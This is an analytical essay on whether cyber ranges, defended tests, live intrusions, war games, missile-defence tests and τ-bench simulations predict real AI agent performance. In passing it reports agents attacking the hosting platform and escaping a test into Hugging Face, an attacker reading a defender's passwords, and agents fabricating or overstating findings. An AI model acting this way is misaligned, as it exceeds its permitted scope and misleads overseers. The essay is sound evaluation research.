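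In their summary, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%. That range leaves out alias2-mini's failure on the company network and the runs with a defender on a single machine, where the attacker still collected 60% to 70% of the flags.

The defenders' head start and complete knowledge of the network probably made them look more effective than they would be in practice. Real security teams know their own networks, but they rarely get half an hour to prepare just before an intrusion. The attacker was also noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concede that this probably exaggerates how well the defenders detect attacks. On the other hand, alias2-mini used instructions written for Opus 4.6 and might have done better with instructions written for it.

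The researchers also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Several work for Alias Robotics, which developed alias2-mini and supplies it to clients, and others work for CYBER RANGES. Both companies stand to gain if people conclude that undefended tests are obsolete and AI defenders are effective. The paper's abstract suggests that models like alias2-mini can be "competent defenders", which is generous given the defender's failure on the company network. However, the paper reports that failure in enough detail for readers to correct the headline figures.

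Running two agents at once also created problems that don't arise with an inert target. In one run, the agents shared a host machine, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines. Attackers that were blocked also began attacking the platform that hosted the exercise, until their instructions prohibited it. Something similar happened on a larger scale in other tests in July 2026.

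### When the defender has to keep services running

An earlier study from the same group did penalise defenders for breaking things. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, entered AI teams in 23 attack-and-defence contests, where each team guards a vulnerable machine while trying to break into the other team's identical one. Every team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, both running Claude Sonnet 4, and each contest lasted 15 minutes. The organisers checked throughout whether each machine's services were still working.

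The defending agent fixed at least one weakness in 54.3% of the 46 team results, while the attacking agent got into the opposing machine in 28.3%, a statistically significant difference. But the defenders' rate fell to 23.9% when a successful defence also required keeping every service available, and to 15.2% when it required keeping the opponent out as well. Neither lower rate differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

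This doesn't show that attack and defence are equally effective. With so few matches, a gap between 28.3% and 15.2% could easily be real. If every team's result is independent, the plausible range runs from a few percentage points in the defenders' favour to about 30 in the attackers'. The attackers also had a harder task, since they had to get into someone else's machine knowing only its address, while the defenders only had to fix one weakness on a machine they already had full access to.

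The definition of success matters even more than the sample size. The attackers got into 13 of the 46 machines, so the defenders succeeded 72% of the time if success means keeping intruders out. But the defender also fixed a weakness and kept everything running on only 7 of the 33 machines without an intruder. On many of the others the attacker simply failed, and a better attacker might have got in. Only 3 of the 11 matches that produced a winner were decided by capturing flags. For an organisation deciding whether to deploy an AI defender on its network, the damage the defender does to its own services may matter as much as the attacks it stops.

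### The network and the defender

In June 2026, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published *Synthetic APTs*, a follow-up to their earlier study on the same two CYBER RANGES networks. They instructed Opus 4.6 to imitate five state-linked hacking groups and ran each imitation against both defenders on both networks, for 20 runs in total. All 10 runs on the company network ended in a compromise. On the military network, the defence held in nine runs and the tenth was a draw.

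Balassone and colleagues conclude that the network's layout alone determined who won. The military network was divided into isolated sections that stopped the attacker at the edge, whereas an intruder could move easily around the company network. This fits the earlier result in which alias2-mini successfully defended the military network without detecting the attack, since isolation works whether or not anyone is monitoring the network.

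Counting wins hides a large difference between the defenders, though. On the company network, the numbers of machines taken were:

| Defender | April 2026 study | June 2026 follow-up | Average in follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 and 11 | not tested | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 | 4.6 |
| alias2-mini | 11 | 6, 10, 10, 11, 12 | 9.8 |

For each of the five imitated groups, the attacker took over fewer machines against Opus 4.6 than against alias2-mini. A company would care a great deal whether it lost two machines or ten, even if the researchers score both as wins for the attacker.

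The win-or-lose labels are also less reliable than they look. Balassone and colleagues count a run as a compromise if the attacker gains control of the domain or spreads to at least three machines, and as a successful defence if it takes no more than one. In one run on the company network, Opus 4.6 confined the attacker to two firewalls, which meets neither definition, but they counted it as a compromise. In a run on the military network, the attacker also took two machines, but they counted it as a successful defence because the breach came after the defender's session had ended.

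Every run in the follow-up had a defender, so the study can't show what the attacker would have done alone. Together, the two studies suggest that a strong AI defender on a weak network limits the damage but doesn't reliably prevent a takeover, and that a poor one may not help. In one run, the attacker controlled the whole domain within 84 minutes and Opus 4.6, the strong defender, never noticed. In another, Opus 4.6's own security changes caused five separate problems.

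*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) builds defences into a range without adding a full AI defender. Its eight networks contain 156 internal machines, some with antivirus-style protection or honeypots, decoys that reveal an intruder who touches them. The best of six systems, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, completed 31.7% of the tasks that begin after an attacker has gained a foothold, and 46.3% with more detailed hints. The agents set off honeypots and left warning signs, although some found ways past the protection on individual machines.

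These results are consistent with the finding that AI attackers are noisy. They don't show how much the defences lowered the scores, because the 31.7% covers networks both with and without defences. GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. That 30% is close to the 31.7% only by coincidence, because it counts complete attacks on a single network, while the 31.7% counts separate tasks across eight networks.

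### Whose skill does a defended test measure?

The research organisation RAND came to favour active defenders after its own security tasks stopped being difficult. In an earlier study, RAND had given people up to eight hours to work on capture-the-flag tasks with AI chatbots from August 2025. Even participants with technical backgrounds almost never solved the harder tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, then solved each of the same tasks in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions it was given required no real security knowledge.

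Sperisen and colleagues share AISI's concern that tests with passive targets may soon be so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models. They add that tests of attack alone leave out how AI helps defenders. If a new model makes attackers twice as effective and defenders three times as effective, a test with no defender measures only the attackers' gain. They therefore want tests with defenders who can detect and counter attacks.

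With an active defender, the result depends on which defender the testers choose, a drawback that Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge, along with the extra cost and complexity. On the company network, for example, the same attacking model took an average of 4.6 machines from one defender and 9.8 from another. Neither number is the attacker's "real" ability, and testers could make a model look safe or dangerous by picking a strong or weak defender.

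But an undefended test also involves a choice of defender, in this case one who does nothing. That is a reasonable stand-in for a small business with no security staff, but a poor one for a bank. A score from a defended test is useful if the defender resembles the one a real attacker would meet. These studies used only software defenders, so none of them establishes that resemblance for human security teams. They also don't compare their scores with results from attacks on live networks.

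Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see an advantage in using AI on both sides. As models improve, the defender improves too, so the test stays difficult without being redesigned. But this also makes progress harder to see. If next year's attacker takes six machines from next year's defender, the score will be the same as this year's, but a company still using this year's defender could lose far more machines. Testing against a fixed defender would reveal that change until attackers could beat it every time.

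## Do attacking agents perform on live networks as they do on test networks?

Evidence from live networks ranges from attacks the network's owner arranged to attacks by criminals and spies. More hostile settings provide more realistic evidence, but they also make a success rate harder to calculate.

### An arranged attack on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison. The researchers had AI agents and ten human professionals look for weaknesses in a large university's computer science networks, which have about 8,000 machines. Each professional got $2,000, a student-level account and up to ten hours to work. The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models and a separate module checks each finding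 before submitting it. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

Each weakness earned points for technical difficulty and for the damage it could do, from 1 point for a minor finding to 8 for a critical one. Participants who confirmed a weakness without exploiting it got fewer points for difficulty. The two best professionals and the agents that found anything scored as follows:

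| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. The result doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since that version would still have come third on the number of valid findings alone. The one professional who beat it had scouted the network from outside before the exercise began. The cost advantage is less clear, because the mixed version cost $59 an hour to run, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour but beat only half the professionals.

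ARTEMIS also reported false findings much more often than the professionals did. Seven of the 22 findings from its two versions were wrong, compared with 2 of the professionals' 71. In one case it reported a successful login when the website had only sent it back to the login page. The scoring formula has no penalty for false findings, although university staff would have to investigate each one. Capture-the-flag scores don't measure this weakness, because an agent that claims a flag it doesn't have simply fails the task.

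The study also shows that such puzzles can distinguish poorly between agents. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS solved 48.6%, and GPT-5 running in the older CyAgent software solved 45.9%. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. On the university network, the same two agents scored 53.2 and 19.4, likely in part because CyAgent stopped after just under two hours, while ARTEMIS could keep working for the full period. But ARTEMIS made only six valid findings to CyAgent's four, and each agent had a single run, so the size of ARTEMIS's advantage is uncertain.

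The university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked. The machines and users were real, but the defenders were cooperative. The comparison with the professionals is reasonably fair because they worked on the same network. However, if ARTEMIS set off more alarms than they did, it benefited more from these approvals and might have ranked lower under normal blocking.

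### AISI's search of its own platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a similar two-week exercise on the institute's own cloud platform. The target was a staging copy, with the same defences and monitoring as the working platform but no real data. Nobody had deliberately made it breakable, as a range designer would, so any weaknesses were ones that AISI's engineers had missed or accepted.

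The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and had to reach information that a researcher shouldn't be able to read. One model found a five-step way to do this, for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI says combining steps like this resembles the skill its cyber ranges assess, but The Last Ones has 32 steps. AISI also doesn't give the number of attempts, so the result can't confirm a success rate.

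False alarms were a problem here too. When models only read the platform's source code, they produced the most reports of serious flaws, but an experienced engineer found that many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. Checking the reports took so much time that this method required the most human work, even though it was the easiest to set up.

In AISI's test, a basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of its aggressive behaviour. On this platform, whether the owner would have stopped a real intruder depends on which alarm system they had bought and how quickly someone acted on the alerts, which AISI did not test.

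### An espionage campaign with human supervisors

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered attacks on roughly 30 organisations, none of which had agreed to be targets. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and the victims included major technology companies and government agencies.

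Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example from its report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. These figures measure effort, not how much the outcome depended on people. Human operators picked the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, authorised the use of stolen login details and decided what data to take. If Claude would have failed without those decisions, 10% to 20% greatly understates the operators' contribution to the outcome.

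Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have login details that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, and Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* argues that this slowed the campaign. The errors resemble those of ARTEMIS, one version of which used Claude models from the same period. Newer models may make fewer of these errors, but a range that counts only completed steps wouldn't show the improvement.

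### A criminal campaign with a visible denominator

The best documented case from 2026 came to light because the attackers left their control panels open to the internet. The panels were part of Cairn, open-source software that coordinates AI agents. *Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) describes more than 20 panels that the security company NorForge considers probably malicious. Fourteen appeared to belong to the same Chinese-language operation and contained over 1,100 attack projects. The panels also listed failed attacks, so they provide rare evidence of how often agents fail.

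*One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the agents tried to breach more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops, and succeeded at sites belonging to over 100 companies. That is a success rate of roughly 8%, although it divides companies by websites, and one company can own several. A typical task described its targets as working shops with a certain amount of traffic, so the operator seems to have chosen them for their business rather than for known weaknesses, which makes the 8% more informative than most figures from real attacks.

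NorForge estimated total spending on AI models at about $5,000, or about $50 per success. That is about $4 per website attempted, compared with a median of $168 per GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy range. More spending per site might have raised the success rate. The panels didn't record token use, so nobody can check the estimate against them.

But the 8% isn't directly comparable to a range score, because breaking into a shop's website is a much smaller achievement than taking over a company's whole network. SharkNinja, one of the companies named in Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), said that the intrusion involved a separate product-support site and that the company had contained it. Cummins was still investigating a possible attack on a vendor-run website. Reuters couldn't establish whether the attacker had taken data. Some of the claimed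 breaches may also be exaggerated, since the agents recorded their own findings and NorForge directly confirmed only one.

### Who gets counted

Most reports of real attacks leave out the total number of attempts, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. A company that blocks an intruder may never learn that an AI agent was involved, and it has little reason to publicize the failed attack. Occasionally, many failures do become visible. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days of one software update in October 2026. Most of them didn't work, and AI had probably written them. Someone who studied only the resulting break-ins would miss these failures and get a much better impression of AI's abilities.

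Investigators also mostly see the attackers who get caught. Cisco Talos, a security research group, has collected logs of attackers' prompts to AI models, and says it can do so because attackers make mistakes. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, which excludes any that its automated safeguards and investigators didn't notice. NorForge found no obvious state-sponsored activity on the open Cairn panels, and Snorre Fagerland assumes such groups know how to secure a dashboard. The most skilled users of attacking agents could be largely missing from all three collections.

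The victims are also not a random sample of organisations. In early 2026, a small group of hackers, or perhaps one person, used AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls in five weeks. The Star's *Hackers used AI to breach 600 firewalls in weeks, Amazon says* (2026) explains that they exploited weak security, such as simple passwords. A list of victims can't show whether strong defences stop AI attackers, because it leaves out the attacks that failed. Suppose attackers try 900 weakly defended companies and 100 well-defended ones, and break into 10% of each. The victims will be 90 weakly defended companies and 10 well-defended ones, even though the defences made no difference.

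Many of the reports also come from companies with something to sell. NorForge sells security, and a dramatic campaign is good publicity. An account of Claude attacking governments is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it also advertises the model's ability and the company's vigilance. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and acknowledges that the cases aren't typical misuse. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models and credits their safeguards, but such a finding depends on how hard someone looked. Irregular points out that attackers can spread their work across several AI providers so that none of them sees the whole operation.

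If Anthropic is right, however, ranges and real attacks also differ in the models used. The Anthropic models in its misuse cases were from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families, whereas a Mythos model finished The Last Ones. AISI had also switched off cyber safeguards for its tests on Zero Energy. Criminals may get worse results than the ranges suggest simply because they can't use the same systems.

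### Which range findings hold up

Live attacks most strongly support the test-network finding that agents can chain many steps together. In one case in Anthropic's 2026 report, attackers using AI went from a single stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a four-day campaign in July 2026 in which agents started from one Taiwanese government portal, mapped 21 connected systems and compromised 85 accounts. Tenable sells security products, and further investigation may change the exact numbers, but the pattern recurs in reports about different attackers and models.

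Real attacks also support RAND's finding that agents can make up for a user's lack of skill. Researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server an attacker had used. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker often gave only vague instructions, and Claude worked out the rest. The sessions documented breaches of at least 14 companies, but the article notes that nothing in the logs confirmed that the attacker made money from the stolen data. A test range would have counted each breach as a success even if the attacker earned nothing.

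Google's analysts found that automated attack tools gave up stealth for speed and left obvious traces, which matches the noisy agents seen on test networks. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because investigators are most likely to find noisy attacks. Reports of real attacks might look much the same even if half of all attacking agents were quiet.

Some attackers also adapt in ways that a range with fixed defences doesn't capture. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI to check whether security products had detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. A fixed defence that stops an agent in a six-hour exercise might not stop a group that can return the next week with new tools. People still chose the targets in these operations and reviewed what the agents had stolen. However, people didn't choose the target when OpenAI agents broke into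 the AI platform Hugging Face. PBS reports that those agents were supposed to stay inside a test.

None of this evidence shows how often an agent would succeed against a well-defended organisation. The espionage campaign comes closest, because it had a known number of targets and some of them probably had strong security. If the "handful" of successful intrusions means five out of 30 targets, the success rate was 17%, but with so few targets the plausible range is about 6% to 35%. That range assumes Anthropic found every successful intrusion. Human operators also chose the targets and approved the important steps, so an agent working alone could have done considerably worse.

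## What does an exercise show when the opponent must follow rules?

Criminals and spies don't report their failed attacks, and nobody can ask them to attack on a particular day. An organisation that wants a skilled opponent and a complete record therefore has to stage a red-team exercise under rules of engagement, which set out what each side may do.

Each rule affects what the result means. If defenders know the date, they can put their best people on shift and check their equipment beforehand. If the organisers forbid a method, such as tricking employees into giving up passwords, the exercise provides no evidence about that method. A fixed end date helps defenders, since a real intruder could wait for months. Defenders who know what the attackers are after can guard that and neglect everything else. Somebody also has to settle disputes and decide when to intervene, which gives organisers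 with an interest in the outcome many chances to influence it. Most of these rules favour the defenders, but some can help the attackers.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the US military ran a three-week war game called Millennium Challenge 2002, which combined computer simulation with live troops. It cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members, according to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015). The organisers wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", a set of ideas for winning wars quickly through better information and coordination. In the scenario, set in 2007, a Blue team of 350 people played the United States, and a Red team of 90, led by the retired Marine lieutenant general Paul Van Riper, played an adversary in the Gulf. General Buck Kernan, who led the command running the game, said beforehand that it was "free play" and that Red could win.

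Blue began with an ultimatum that included a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. Red launched missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. According to Zenko, Red sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, within about ten minutes.

Kernan had live troops waiting to practise a landing, so he told the controllers to refloat the ships. Van Riper wrote in his report to the organisers, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2002), that the controllers ruled only four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship. They had reached that number by working out how many ships Blue needed to continue. The Pentagon declassified part of the report only after a request that took 11 years and a review by five agencies,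 according to the National Security Archive (2024).

His report also lists the restrictions on Red. Before the fighting began, the controllers stopped Red from attacking Blue's ships on their way into the Gulf. Red also couldn't start significant attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because Blue had too few staff to play around the clock. Zenko says the night-time ban applied to both sides, but the messages in Van Riper's report show that from 29 July only Blue could start land battles at night.

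On the same day, the exercise director began sending orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. The controllers had Red turn on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and planned to switch off any that survived. They also forbade Red to shoot at the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper asked to use chemical weapons if Blue invaded the mainland, but the director refused, saying it would be out of character. Six days into the game, Van Riper stopped commanding Red and became an adviser.

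The controllers intervened more heavily after that. On 5 August, Blue couldn't gather enough force to take four disputed islands, so the controllers told Red to surrender two of them. Blue also couldn't find the fictional Red commander with its own sensors. The controllers supplied his location every day from 5 August until his scheduled death on 9 August.

Van Riper already thought the concepts were dangerous, and Zenko writes that he set out to expose their shortcomings, so he was not a neutral witness. But in his report he rated how much each restriction affected the assessment, and judged several to be minor, including news coverage that favoured Blue. The organisers' final report also supports his main complaint. In a passage Zenko quotes, the organisers admitted that Red's free play was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". In the same report's opening summary,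 U.S. Joint Forces Command called the game the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

Kernan defended the game at a September 2002 press briefing, transcribed in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said Van Riper had treated it as an exercise when it was an experiment. The organisers wanted to see how a headquarters would plan and carry out a landing, and they had the transport planes for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing area with chemicals, a real commander would have waited or gone elsewhere, but Kernan had no time to wait and few other training areas. He denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance.

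He also argued that the simulation had put the fleet in an unrealistic position. The live ships had to stay in training lanes close to shore, and the software moved the simulated ships to match them. The organisers had switched off some of the simulated ships' self-defences because the defences kept attacking civilian traffic.

Kernan had good reasons for refloating the ships, since nobody would want to send thousands of troops home because of a simulated battle in the first week. But the same reasons make Blue's eventual victory useless as evidence that the concepts work, because the organisers had chosen the result. They also make it impossible to know how many ships Red would have sunk if the fleet had been further out with all its defences on. Van Riper's report mentions a recalculation that removed every hit by an air-launched missile, because the software hadn't let Blue shoot those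 missiles down. The recalculation saved only one ship, but it didn't correct for the fleet's position or the defences that were switched off.

The most useful finding came from the part of the game when Red was still fairly free. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiments, said Blue's new intelligence process was supposed to let the staff "see all, know all" but had obviously failed. Blue's commander suspected an attack, but his staff didn't see it coming, even though they had some warning. A Blue intelligence summary written nine days before the game described signs of training for a simultaneous strike on an important US ship. Red then flew a rehearsal with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft, and Blue didn't react. The staff would have missed these signs wherever the simulation had placed the ships.

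### Missile-defence intercept tests

In his report, Van Riper also warned readers to draw "absolutely no conclusions" from Blue's success at missile defence. According to the report, Blue's ships fired 117 interceptors at ballistic missiles, although at most 50 suitable interceptors could have existed in 2007.

Live intercept tests avoid that problem by using real interceptors. The US Ground-based Midcourse Defense system is meant to stop long-range missiles aimed at the United States. Each interceptor carries a kill vehicle that destroys a warhead by hitting it in space. Wright (2019), in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018*, explains that the kill vehicle's sensors detect objects only as points of light until a second or two before impact, so it has to tell a warhead from a decoy by brightness and flicker. Wright wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy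 group critical of the system, but much of his evidence comes from Pentagon briefings and videos.

Missile defence crews know when a test is coming. Before a test in May 2017, they knew the day and the rough time window, according to Breaking Defense. Vice Admiral James Syring, who then ran the Missile Defense Agency, said this was unavoidable because organisers must clear ships and aircraft from large parts of the ocean. He also rejected claims that the test was a set-up. The target had no homing beacon, and nobody told the system when the target had launched.

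Knowing the date probably matters less than the information stored in the kill vehicle beforehand. Wright says this includes how the warhead and decoys will look, which an attacker would be unlikely to provide. In a 2000 test, a balloon decoy failed to inflate properly. Ronald Kadish, who ran the programme, said on camera, "The decoy is not going to look exactly like what we expected", and called this a problem for the system. The kill vehicle then failed to separate from its booster rocket, so nobody found out how serious the problem was.

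The choice of decoys made the task easier too. In 1997 and 1998, the programme flew two kill vehicles past a group of objects, and their sensors couldn't distinguish the mock warhead from some of the decoys. Wright says later tests used decoys that were easy to tell apart from the warhead. The balloon in the first intercept test, in 1999, looked about six times brighter than the warhead. The programme planned to try a tumbling warhead, which is harder to hit, in 2001 and 2002, but hadn't done so by the end of 2018.

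Accounts of the decoys in the 2017 test differ. Breaking Defense reported that they were designed to look as much like the warhead as possible. Wright examined the agency's video and saw what appeared to be a single decoy, much dimmer than the warhead. Few details are public, but if Wright is correct, the decoy was easy to distinguish from the warhead.

The success rate depends on how people count the tests. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) gives 12 successes in 19 attempts since 1999, but it also lists eight failures, which would make 20 attempts. The totals are consistent if the agency counted a 2019 test with two interceptors as two successes and left out a failed 2004 test because interception wasn't an objective. But then it should also have left out a 2006 success for the same reason.

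Lewis and Grego (2021) list one result per test in *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests*. They note that the Pentagon's test office scored the 2006 test as "no kill" because the kill vehicle struck only a glancing blow.

| Method of counting, 1999–2019 | Successes | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's figure | 12 | 19 | 63% |
| One result per test | 11 | 19 | 58% |
| One result per test, with the 2006 test as a failure | 10 | 19 | 53% |

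An attacker could choose to fire at night, but every successful test in their table took place during the day. The one test they mark as a night launch failed when the kill vehicle didn't separate from its booster.

In October 2025, the US Missile Defense Agency objected to *A House of Dynamite*, a film in which two interceptors miss a missile heading for Chicago. In an internal memo, it claimed a "100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade". *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right* (Grego, 2025) points out that the agency had run only three tests in the previous ten years. With no failures in three independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 63%. Including a success from June 2014 lowers the bound to 53%. The agency couldn't have gone back much further, because the test before that, in July 2013, failed.

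The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, draws a narrower conclusion in *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, its review for the 2025 financial year. It credits the system with a demonstrated ability to defend against "a small number" of missiles with "simple countermeasures". This means the system can stop such missiles, but doesn't establish how often it would. DOT&E adds that the Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a new capability rather than to be realistic. An earlier Pentagon review, cited by Wright, found that none of the tests from 2010 to 2014 had used complex countermeasures.

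The agency replies that its tests are harder than critics admit and aren't its only evidence. Syring said the 2017 target flew higher, farther and faster than any before it, and that targets represent the missiles North Korea or Iran might have three years later. According to the agency's test record, flight tests also supply data for computer models, which can then be used to verify the system's performance. This is sensible when a single test costs between $210 million and $360 million. But DOT&E finds significant gaps in the independent checking of those models. It also says nobody can fully assess the system without a simulation of all of it, and the agency stopped funding one in 2024.

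The failures are easier to interpret. The kill vehicle failed to separate from its booster in 2000, 2002 and 2013, and in two other tests the interceptor never left the ground. The targets did not cause these failures, so the same failures could happen in a real attack.

### Red teams and AI systems

A company that hires a red team to attack its AI model faces similar choices on a smaller budget. It might give the testers two weeks, let them use the model but not see how its safeguards work, and forbid them from attacking the company's staff or customers. The number of failures they find will depend on these choices as well as on the model.

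The university network study gives some idea of how much the choice of tester matters. With the same pay and time limit, the best professional submitted 13 findings and the other nine averaged 6.4. If the university had hired only one of those nine, it would probably have learned of about half as many weaknesses in the same network. Preparation may have mattered as well as skill, since the best professional had scouted the network beforehand.

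With more time, testers can make more attempts and learn from the ones that fail. In CAISI's hijacking tests, repeated attempts raised the success rate. Better access also helps testers learn from failures, because they can see which safeguard blocked a request instead of seeing only a refusal.

Pay affects how testers search. A tester on a flat fee has little financial reason to continue after finding enough to fill a respectable report, while one paid per failure may collect twenty easy failures and ignore a difficult one that would do more harm. A developer that decides which failures qualify for payment also has some control over the final count.

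A large effort can find failures that a small one would miss. CAISI's public hijacking competition drew 250,000 attempts against 13 models, or about 19,000 per model if participants spread them evenly. Suppose attacks on one of these models succeed once in 5,000 attempts on average, and the attempts are independent. An exercise of 19,000 attempts would then find at least one failure about 98% of the time, while a contractor who made 500 attempts would find one only about 10% of the time. The contractor would usually report, accurately, that the model had resisted every attack.

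When a team finds no weakness in a model, how reassuring that is depends on how likely the team was to find one that was there. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has a certain serious flaw. If it hires a team that would find such a flaw 90% of the time and the team finds nothing, the chance that the flaw exists falls to 9%. With a team that would find it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 41%. Companies rarely know which kind of team they have hired. Even when a very good team finds nothing, the result covers only the methods the team was allowed to use, and defences that did well against fixed sets of attacks have often failed against opponents who adapted.

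Counts from different exercises are hard to compare for the same reason. If a developer's red team finds ten failures one year and four the next, the model may be safer, or the developer may have hired a cheaper team that missed more. The count also doesn't predict how often the model will fail in ordinary use, because testers pick the prompts most likely to make it fail.

### What exercises do well

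A single confirmed failure proves that the system can fail, no matter how few people tested it or how much they were paid. CAISI's competition proved that all 13 models tested could be hijacked. The main check is whether the exercise's rules or setting caused the failure. They may have caused some of the losses in Millennium Challenge, where the fleet was too close to shore, but they don't explain why three missile-defense kill vehicles failed to separate from their boosters.

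Exercises also train the people who take part. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, who commanded Blue, admitted that Van Riper had "sunk my damn navy" and said everyone had learned from it. He estimated that he set up at least 20 red teams in later commands. Blue also fended off Red's later attacks in the game, but by then Red was so restricted that this is weak evidence of how much Blue had learned.

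Some of the most useful findings from an exercise are ones nobody planned to look for. In one Millennium Challenge strike on a weapons site, a Blue specialist chose a munition suited to the weapons Blue expected to find there, and the decision never reached the commander. The site also held something else, and Kernan said the strike would have had "horrific effects" on civilians.

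## Do agents that succeed with simulated customers succeed with people?

Ordinary customers want a refund or a different flight, and they don't care whether the agent passes a test. They aren't trying to make it fail, but they forget order numbers, misread questions and lose patience, and simulated customers may not. The most direct evidence on how much this matters comes from τ-bench, because researchers have run its tasks with both simulated customers and people.

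### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks set in an imaginary online shop and 50 in an imaginary airline. Each business has a database, a written policy and a set of software tools. The shop's database lists 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and the agent has 15 tools, most of them for looking up or changing records. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, among other rules.

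A language model plays the customer from instructions that the agent can't see. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The conversation continues until the simulated customer ends it or the agent has taken 30 actions.

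The score for each task is:

r = r_action × r_output

The first term is 1 if the final database matches the correct one, and 0 otherwise. In Mei Davis's case, the only change in the correct database is the water bottle's return. The second term is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, here the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. This scoring is fast and needs no human judge. However, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass while breaking the policy, for example by processing a return before the customer has confirmed it.

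Comparing databases works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran an agent on each task and rewrote the customer's instructions until they saw no ambiguity. The tasks therefore leave out customers who haven't decided whether they want a refund or a replacement.

They also measured consistency as the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models they tested, completed 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of succeeding on all eight attempts was below 25%. Only the wording of the conversation changed between attempts. People differ in more than wording, so an agent this sensitive to phrasing might be even less consistent with them.

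### The same tasks with people

In their March 2026 comparison of people and simulators, Zhou and colleagues collected three conversations for each task, 495 in total, from the 451 participants. They also had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so differences in its success rate should come from the customers.

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8%. A company that relied on that simulator would expect about 22 failures per 100 conversations and get about 36. If the 495 conversations with people are independent, chance could move the 63.6% figure by about four points either way, which is too little to explain the 14-point gap. However, choosing the highest of 31 results somewhat exaggerates the gap.

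The simulated customers also wrote differently from people. These are the figures for GPT-4o as the customer:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing "please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
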